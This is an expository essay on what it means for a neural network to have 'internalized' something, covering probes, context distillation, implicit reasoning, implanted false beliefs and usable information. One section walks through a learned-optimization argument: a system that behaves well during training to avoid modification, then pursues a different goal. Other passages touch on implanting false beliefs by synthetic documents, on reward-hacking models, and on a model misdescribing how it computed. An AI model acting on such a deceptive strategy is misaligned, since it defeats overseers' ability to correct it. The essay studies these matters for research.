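# What It Means to Say That a Neural Network Has Internalized Something

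## What the claim says and what would make it well defined

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with many numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers, and no programmer writes the steps the program should follow, so people who see it perform well want to know what it has learned. A common answer is that the network has "internalized" something, perhaps a concept, a method of calculation, the layout of its surroundings or a set of values. We normally use the word for people, as when a child internalizes a parent's rules, and there is no agreed account of what would make it true of a network.

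One much-discussed claim concerns Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported on OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Researchers then found that they could recover the contents of the board from the numbers inside the network, and that altering those numbers to fit a different board changed the predicted moves to match. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that the network learned "an internalized, accurate-but-imperfect model of the board state".

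Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, accepts these findings, having tried with collaborators to disprove some of them and failed, but still does not conclude that OthelloGPT has a world model. On Mitchell's definition, a world model has to be abstract and efficient to use as well as causally active. OthelloGPT may instead have many narrow rules, each tied to a few squares, that together give the right answer nearly every time. Mitchell and Freeborn disagree about what a network must have to qualify, not about any measurement, and it is not clear that a new measurement would bring them to agree. Mitchell counts it against OthelloGPT that what it learned would not carry over easily to a ten-by-ten board. Freeborn could accept that and keep the conclusion, having credited another network with understanding addition modulo 113 while seeing no sign that it grasped arithmetic in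 general.

### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The weights determine what the network computes, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are the numbers the neurons output as the network processes a particular input, so they vary with the input. For example, the OthelloGPT examined in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) has 25.3 million weights in eight layers, and after each layer it holds 512 activations for every move in the game so far.

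Training starts from weights that do nothing useful. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss function scores how far its output is from the wanted one. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. OthelloGPT trained on 20 million games this way. The score depends only on outputs, so two networks can do equally well with quite different internal computations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate this with tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. One could easily write a program that predicts every next board from a stored table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

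To find out which route a network takes, researchers have to look inside it. One tool is the probe, a second and much smaller program that a researcher trains after the network is finished. It takes the network's activations as input and guesses some property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks from within, gives the form of the simplest kind, the linear probe:

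$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researcher fits to examples with known answers, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a guess $\hat{y}$. The property being guessed is the target. A decoder is any function from activations to a guess about the target, and a probe is a decoder fitted to labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the target. Low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

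The other tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes some activations while the network is running and records the effect on the output. In the Othello case, the researcher keeps the list of moves the same, changes the activations until the probe's output shows a different disc on one square, and checks whether the predicted moves are now legal on the altered board. Freeborn points out that people easily confuse what the two tools establish. A probe mainly supports the claim that information is present, while an intervention mainly supports the claim that the network's behavior depends on it.

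### Five uses of the word

Sometimes "internalized" means that a network no longer needs help that it once needed. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a method for writing the contents of a text into a language model's weights. The method succeeds if the model then behaves "as if c were provided in context", where c is the text. The help can also be a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that language models often write out before they answer. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalization as a change in weights after which a system that used to take many steps "implements the same procedure in far fewer steps".

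Their formal definition is weaker than that sentence. It requires the new network to give the same output as the old many-step process on every input, and to do so faster. It does not require the same procedure, so a network that reached the same answers by a shortcut would satisfy it. Tsilivis and colleagues report that this kind of training can lead to shortcuts, which do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

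Freeborn uses the term differently in the remark about the Othello board. The remark comes right after the probe results and before the discussion of what happens when researchers alter the activations, so its only support at that point is that a decoder can recover the board from the activations. Cao and colleagues have a similar result for the rules of the game. Their linear probes separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as placing a disc on an occupied square.

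It is a good deal more demanding to say that a network carries out a certain algorithm. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) concerns a network that must find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, the digit at position $D$ (counting from zero on the right):

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

With $N = 45$, $B = 4$ and $D = 1$, a person following the formula divides 45 by 4, drops the fraction to get 11, and takes the remainder of 11 after division by 4, which is 3. Suppose a probe finds the 11 in the activations. The network may have computed its answer from the 11, or it may have computed the answer another way and left the 11 unused. The probe result is consistent with both, so distinguishing them requires a causal test.

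Authors do not even agree on whether memorizing counts as internalizing. In Freeborn's arithmetic example, the network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Freeborn describes two ways for it to fit its training examples: it "internalizes a distributed lookup table" of the sums it has seen, or it internalizes a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) instead contrasts a lookup table, which returns stored outputs for inputs it has already met, with internalized structure, which yields a principled output for new inputs. So a network that can only do the sums it has memorized has internalized something in Freeborn's sense but not in the second paper's.

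For people who build agents, systems that act in an environment over many steps, the thing to internalize is usually the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, describes attempts to "fold environment dynamics directly into the agent's parameters", so that the agent can anticipate what its actions will do without consulting a separate simulator. The result is usually called an internalized world model, but "world model" is also an unsettled term. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), people in computer vision often use it for a generator of video or 3D scenes, whereas for agents it means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and progress in one sense may not be comparable with progress in another. Li and colleagues deliberately require something weaker, a representation of the current state that need not predict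 what actions do.

The remaining use concerns goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, asks that Claude's refusal to do plainly wrong things come from "internalized good values" and not just from the company's approval of such refusals. An earlier AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), draws a similar contrast, which it credits to Paul Christiano. It describes two ways the training objective could enter a trained system that pursues an objective of its own. In internalization, the system's own objective shifts until it reliably matches the training objective. In modeling, the system acquires accurate information about the training objective but goes on pursuing something else. A system that only models the training objective might behave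 perfectly throughout training, because good scores protect it from modification, and a probe might find an excellent description of that objective in its activations.

A model can therefore pass tests of behavior and decodability even when the claim about its goals is false. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), a proposal to train models on an engineered worldview, addresses this by defining internalization as five measurable properties that must hold together. References to the worldview do not count, because a model can learn its vocabulary without adopting its objectives. Four properties are behavioral, including steadiness under pressure that brings no new evidence. The fifth requires the model's internal representations to differ from those of a model that merely imitates the worldview. A model that passes only the behavioral tests is "behaviorally aligned, but not yet verified".

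### How definite a term can be

A word can have five uses and still be clear, as "bank" is, if each use has a fixed meaning. A term is loose if, even within a single use, two people who know all the facts can disagree about whether it applies without either being mistaken. Other terms are observer-relative, which means that their meaning becomes fixed once someone, the observer, has stated certain choices. A few terms are observer-free because their meaning is fixed without any such choices.

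Much current talk about the insides of networks is loose, according to people who work on them. Li and colleagues have seen heated conversations about world models in which "it's not clear what people are actually arguing about". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same criticism of the word "representation", which most definitions of internalization rely on. Yetman argues that machine learning researchers use the word so liberally that it "no longer picks out an especially useful theoretical kind". The field often defines what networks do as learning representations, which makes it trivially true that they have some. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained in 2017 that essentially any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output now passes for a representation. By that standard, the claim that OthelloGPT represents the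 board means little more than that something inside the network affects its moves. Yetman proposes four conditions to fix this, including that the system be able to exploit the information it carries.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews research on whether networks learn human concepts and makes a similar complaint. Freiesleben finds a popular argument behind this research. It holds that networks now do things that people do using concepts, so they must have developed the same concepts and must store them in identifiable parts. But Freiesleben says the researchers are vague about what it would mean for a network to represent a learned human concept, so they offer anecdotal evidence and no testable hypotheses.

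Freiesleben's own definition has two conditions. Some part of the network must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating that part must eliminate or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. Freiesleben used these conditions to assess the popular idea that single neurons or similar units store single concepts, and found the evidence very weak. The units often respond only faintly to their supposed concept and do not share its functional role.

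The definition leaves its user to choose how strong the response must be, on which inputs, and how much damage the removal must do. Once those choices are made, the definition is precise and the verdict is not a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a choice, that of a frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometers an hour through a train that travels at 100, the passenger's speed is 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and the two figures do not conflict. The passenger has no definite speed until someone names a frame, but after that there is exactly one correct answer, which instruments can measure and a person can get wrong.

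Reading a target off a network's activations works in much the same way. Write $h(x)$ for the activations on input $x$ and $t(x)$ for the true value of the target. A person may call the target readable if some decoder $g$ in a set $G$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\, g(h(x)) \neq t(x) \,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The claim is that some decoder gets the target $t$ wrong at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from the collection $D$. The observer chooses the target $t$, the admissible class $G$ of decoders (for example, all linear ones), the test inputs $D$ and the tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$. Once these are fixed, whether such a decoder exists in $G$ is a fact about the network on those inputs.

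Mitchell recounts that linear probes of OthelloGPT did poorly when researchers had them classify the squares as black, white or empty, but reached 99.5 percent accuracy when the labels were mine, yours and empty. The activations came from the same kind of network both times, and only the labels had changed. The answer to "Can a linear decoder recover the board?" therefore depends on the labels, and anyone who repeats the work with the same labels should get the same answer. Verdicts under different choices are also related to some extent, because enlarging $G$ or raising $\varepsilon$ can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse. This relation is weaker than the one in physics, where a speed in one frame converts exactly into a speed in another.

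A well-defined claim can still be trivial, though. If $G$ contains every possible function, the inequality is precise, but OthelloGPT satisfies it as long as its activations preserve the list of moves, because the moves determine the board. Li and colleagues therefore count only functions from classes of simple functions that the observer has specified in advance.

Some facts about a network, such as its number of weights or its output on a given input, involve no observer in this sense. The formal definition by Tsilivis and colleagues comes close to that standard. Once someone has specified the old process and a way of measuring running time, it requires only equal outputs on all inputs and less time on each. This requirement also makes the definition hard to satisfy, because a trained network that errs on one input in a million fails it. Anyone who wants to allow such errors has to decide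 which inputs matter and how many errors are too many, which brings back $D$ and $\varepsilon$.

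## Internalized as working without the prompt

A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers often put standing text, such as instructions or a reference document, before the user's question, which changes the model's answers. In the most literal sense of internalization, people say a model has internalized this text when further training has changed its weights so that it gives the same answers without the text. Anyone can check this by comparing the old model's answers with the text to the new model's answers without it. The check requires almost no theory of what happens inside the network.

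### Context distillation

The usual procedure, context distillation, comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The paper used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's answers, but it took up part of the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Training directly on the conversations would have had a different effect. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a high probability to 64 as the next token. A model trained on that list will continue the pattern if someone starts counting, but it has no particular tendency to begin with 64.

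Context distillation instead trains the model on how it behaves when the prompt is there. One copy, the teacher, receives the prompt $c$ together with an input $x$. Another copy, the student, receives only $x$. Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss that *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes in essentially this form:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

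$p_0$ gives the teacher's probability for an output $y$, and $p_\theta$ gives the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the second distribution departs from the first and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is the average divergence over inputs from the collection $D$.

An observer who wants a yes-or-no verdict must again choose the inputs $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which here is the largest loss that still counts as having internalized $c$. For $D$, *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) mentions random strings produced by a rule, a pool of unlabeled examples and text sampled from a language model.

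However, a lookup table can get a perfect score. If $D$ consists of a thousand questions, a program that stores the teacher's probabilities for those questions has a loss of exactly zero, but it can't answer any other question. Testing on new questions reveals this failure, but it cannot show how a student will do on kinds of questions that the test leaves out.

Whether a student passes the test can also depend on the direction in which the divergence is measured. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out that a student trained on its teacher's text must later continue its own text, including its mistakes. In their method, the student writes an answer without the added text, the teacher computes probabilities for each token with the added text, and training reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$. Suppose the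 teacher splits its probability evenly between two answers and the student always gives the first. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$ is infinite because the student never gives the second answer. With a tolerance of 1, the student passes only if the test uses the first divergence.

In most of their experiments, the added text was notes that a model had written about its earlier attempts at similar problems. In the medical experiment, it was instructions already tuned for the task. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

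| Task and model | No added text | Text in the prompt | Distilled, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |

The student beat its teacher every time, perhaps because training also gave it practice on the task. *UniSD* (2026), which uses a related training method, likewise reports an overall score of 73.3 for its student, against 69.0 for the best prompted version of the original model. These results are successes if "internalized" means that the model keeps the benefit of the text, but they fail the stricter standard that the student's outputs match its teacher's. In the 2021 work, however, people who compared the two models in conversation preferred the prompted one about 53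 percent of the time.

*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving the text back to a distilled model can make the model worse. The ordinary loss cannot detect this problem, because the student's inputs from $D$ never include $c$. The paper proposes a further requirement, context invariance, which means that the output should stay stable whether or not the text is present. A training method aimed at this requirement reduced the harm in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task.

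### Taking away the written steps

Written reasoning, like a prompt, is text that comes before the answer, although the model produces it. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) tried to replace it by training a second network to predict the activations of a model that writes out its steps. The paper compares the result to people who have internalized a concept so thoroughly that they go straight to the conclusion. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got better results by simply deleting the steps a few at a time during training.

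Their example is 12 × 34. Long multiplication gives 48 + 360 = 408, and the model writes each number with its digits reversed, which makes the steps easier to predict: 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4. It first learns to produce the whole line. The researchers then remove the first 8 from the training examples and continue training, then remove the 4, and so on until the model has to go straight from the question to 8 0 4. With $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for the written tokens and $s$ for the number removed so far, the loss at each stage is

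$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

"From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT" reports training language models to solve problems with written steps, then gradually removing those steps during further training. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million weights, was tested on multiplication. When trained to answer directly from the start, it solved 29 percent of problems with two four-digit numbers and none with two nine-digit numbers. After the steps were gradually removed, it solved 99 percent of the nine-digit problems, about 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out every step. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, reached 51 percent, compared with 38 percent when trained to answer directly and 68 percent with written steps. Phi-3 3.8B improved very little, reaching 31 percent, compared with 28 percent when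 trained to answer directly and 74 percent with written steps.

A table of memorized problems could not explain the nine-digit result, because there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set had only 808,000 problems. Still, both numbers in every test problem had exactly nine digits, so the 99 percent figure doesn't measure accuracy on, say, a nine-digit number times a six-digit one. Work by Tsilivis and colleagues shows why that could matter. They removed written steps from a network that simulates 25 moves of a simple machine, then tested it on input sequences generated differently from those in training. The more steps they had removed, the lower its accuracy on the new sequences.

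A network may also combine lookup with calculation on a single problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of its internal components calculated, while others acted like a table entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model's misleading explanation described the digit-carrying method taught in school and left out the table. The correct sum would not have revealed the mix of methods either.

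Many later methods keep the steps but stop writing them in words. According to the overview in *INTACT* (2026), the Coconut method feeds the model's final activations at one step back in as the next input, and several successors train these unwritten steps to carry the content of written ones. INTACT itself converts only the first few steps, and the model writes the rest. In *LatentChem* (2026), a model for chemistry problems wrote almost no reasoning when it could take six or more unwritten steps. With fewer, it began writing out its reasoning again without being told to. This model can do without written reasoning only when it has the extra computation, so it would be misleading to say that training had moved the reasoning into the weights.

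### Implanted facts

It is harder to say what a model should do once it has internalized a fact, because a fact can bear on an open-ended range of questions. If a model has internalized the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), this should affect both its recipes and its estimate of what a bakery spends on oven maintenance. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measured how far implanted falsehoods behave like knowledge from ordinary training. Falsehoods suit this test because a model may already have learned a true claim before anyone tried to implant it.

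The researchers used 24 false facts. For each one, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. This procedure is called synthetic document finetuning. They compared it with stating the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions, and with AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites particular associations in the weights.

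The first group of tests measured generality. The model had to do tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also had to make rough estimates that depended on the fact through several steps. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth. Prompting and document training both did well, except on the most blatant falsehoods in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed.

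The second group measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the falsehood, while document-trained models mostly kept to it. Longer reasoning also made little difference. With up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

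For the third group, they trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted facts. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. They also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, using 20 false and 20 true implanted facts as well as ordinary ones, and tested it on facts it had not seen in training. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, though it may respond to the style of the documents rather than to the model's disbelief.

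Results for document training depended heavily on how plausible the falsehood was:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |
| Technical and subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
| Event before the model's training data ends | A golfer turned down a new league in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
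| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |

The gravity case is particularly hard to reduce to a single verdict. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Prompting gives a different mix of results, passing the generality test and the ordinary probe but failing under challenge. Slocum and colleagues talk about the depth of a belief, which suits these results better than a yes or no, but depth still has to combine several measurements that can disagree.

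The kind of training data also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the single description, the model did about as well on direct questions as with varied documents, but much worse on questions about the fact's indirect consequences. A tester who asked only direct questions would have missed the difference. Most falsehoods started to take hold after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

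Later work has found that implanting a fact can also damage a model's knowledge of unrelated matters, which these tests were not designed to catch. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents and then asked them about unrelated things. The probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 percent before training to 55 percent after it. Putting a marker in front of every training document, as Slocum and colleagues had done, removed much of this drift but also weakened the behavior that the documents were meant to instill. The researchers also tried training on the documents at an earlier stage, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. This lowered the probability for Harry Potter to 25 percent.

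*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compares putting a message in the prompt with training it into the weights. Models that learn to cheat on flawed coding tests tend to start misbehaving more widely, but a prompt that presents the cheating as acceptable during that training prevents this. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents containing the same message, and it expressed the belief when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents that linked cheating to a new set of ethical views did shape later behavior as intended, so Jose and Stastny suspect that the difficulty is in overriding an association the model already has. The usual tests of internalization do not include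 further training, but they need to if a prompt is meant partly to influence what a model learns next.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, even use the word for facts that are still in the prompt. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a labeled slot. They then put new facts in the slot and left them there during the test. If the model used a fact but mentioned that the prompt had supplied it, they scored the fact as not internalized. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent with 100 training facts and 86 percent with 10,000, although the model still gave up a fact under pressure more often than a model trained on documents about that particular fact. None of these facts is internalized in the literal sense, because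 the model would lose them if the slot were emptied. Sutradhar and Roger instead measure whether the model presents a fact as its own knowledge. They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust.

### Adopted and modeled objectives

The same limits apply to goals, where more is at stake. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which distinguishes systems that have adopted their training objective from systems that only model it, begins with a simpler way for behavior to mislead. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. Consider two possible objectives:

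$$O_{\text{door}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{red}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the training mazes, the two goals give every route the same score, so an agent behaves the same way whichever goal it pursues, and its behavior there can't show which one it has. Testing the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture would show this, if someone thinks to build one.

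A system that models its training objective but pursues a different one can defeat this remedy. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five rounds. The first two rounds are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training will change its objective to A. An agent that goes to B immediately therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training rounds can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that has worked this out behaves in training exactly like one whose objective is to reach A.

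New test inputs help only if the system cannot tell that they are tests, so the behavioral test is weaker here than in the maze, where the agent had no reason to behave differently when tested. But the argument rests on strong assumptions. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, must know that training selects for a particular objective, and must expect that the threat of being changed will end.

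In a harmless parallel, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the assistant asserted a false claim. Each conversation began with an instruction saying that the claim was false and that the assistant must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. When the conversations carried only a warning that the claim was false, with no instruction to pretend, the model did internalize the more plausible claims. In both cases the model had learned to give answers consistent with the false claim. The researchers could tell the outcomes apart because they knew which text to remove, but someone testing a system like the one in the grid might not know what to change.

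*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also considers a third kind of system, which stores a description of the training objective as knowledge about the world and has the goal of doing whatever that description specifies. This system and the deceptive one use the description for different purposes, but they hold the same information in the same form, so finding it with a probe would not tell them apart.

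## Reading a property off the activations

A probe that finds a description of the training objective in a network's activations shows at least that the activations carry information about the objective. Carrying this information is the weakest condition that a definition of internalization might include. In its simplest form, almost any network meets this condition, including untrained networks.

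The plainest form comes from information theory. The entropy of a target $t$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the target has the value $v$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(t \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations $h$ and draws every conclusion that follows from them. Mutual information is the difference:

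$$I(t; h) = H(t) - H(t \mid h)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe should estimate this quantity, which depends on a target and a collection of inputs but not on the choice of decoder.

The trouble comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function $c$ of an input $x$,

$$I(t; c(x)) \le I(t; x)$$

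A network computes its activations from its input, so they can carry less information about a property than the input does, but never more. If the computation is invertible, meaning that the input could be recovered from the activations, the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model from 2018. As long as no two sentences produce identical activations, BERT's activations hold as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

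Suppose each layer of an untrained network multiplies its inputs by a square matrix of random numbers and then halves every negative result. Such a matrix is invertible with probability 1, and doubling the negative numbers undoes the halving, so with exact arithmetic one can recover the input from the activations. The activations for a photograph of a bird therefore contain all the information about the species that the pixels do. If internalizing a target required only mutual information between the activations and the target, this network would, without learning anything, have internalized everything its input contains.

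### Usable information

The repair is to limit what the decoder may do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an admissible class $G$ of decoders. Each decoder $g$ receives either the activations or nothing at all, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every value of the target. Usable information is

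$$I_G(h \to t) = H_G(t \mid \varnothing) - H_G(t \mid h)$$

$$H_G(t \mid h) = \inf_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log_2 g[h(x)](t(x))\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a penalty. It is 0 if the decoder gave the true value a probability of 1, and 1 bit if the decoder gave it one half. $H_G(t \mid h)$ is the lowest average penalty that decoders in $G$ can reach with the activations, and $H_G(t \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without them. Xu and colleagues require that decoders be able to ignore the activations, so the difference is never negative. When $G$ contains every function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information.

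A small example shows how far the two can differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let the target be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Compare a network whose state is $(x_1, x_2)$ with one whose state also includes the product $x_1x_2$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

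Either state settles the target, which is itself as uncertain as a fair coin, so both carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. Now let $G$ contain only logistic decoders. These compute a score $s$, which is a weighted sum of the state's numbers plus a constant $b$, and give the value 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For the first state, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and whatever the weights are,

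$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

because both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. The decoder needs low scores on the left and high scores on the right, but the two pairs must have the same average, $m$. The penalty is a convex function of the score, so within each pair it is lowest when both scores equal $m$. The average penalty over the four cases is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{-m})$$

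This is smallest at $m = 0$, where it is exactly 1 bit. The decoder could have done as well without the state, so the usable information is 0.

When the state includes the product $x_1x_2$, the decoder can use the score $k(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4x_1x_2 - 1)$, which is $k$ when the target is 1 and $-k$ when it is 0. As $k$ grows, the penalty falls toward zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. An unlimited decoder gains no information from the product, but a layer that computes it has created usable information. This violates the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage because it gives a sense in which a network can add something to its input.

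*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", and in the example the result also depends on how error is measured. A linear decoder that answers 1 whenever at least one of the two bits is 1 gets three of the four cases right, while guessing gets only half. The state $(x_1, x_2)$ therefore looks partly informative to a linear decoder when scored by accuracy, but it has no usable information for a logistic decoder when scored in bits. Once the decoders and the measure of error are fixed, researchers can estimate usable information from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value at a rate that depends on how rich $G$ is. Mutual information is much harder to estimate from long lists of numbers.

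### Control tasks and other baselines

Even with a restricted decoder, an untrained network may score above zero, and a high score may not reflect anything the network did, because the probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of English text, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" got the tag for adverbs, every "cat" in the text counted as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

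| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, and it could memorize nearly all the random tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell words apart.

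Pimentel and colleagues rejected the worry behind control tasks. They argued that if the goal is to measure mutual information, a probe that learns the task shows that the information is there, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. But because the input sentence always holds at least as much information as the activations, they also doubted that probing for mutual information is well founded, and they called for a formal account of how easily a decoder can extract a property. Usable information is one such account. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed another, which scores the whole trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy.

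*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so a high control score may partly reflect information in the network's activations. The paper's probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

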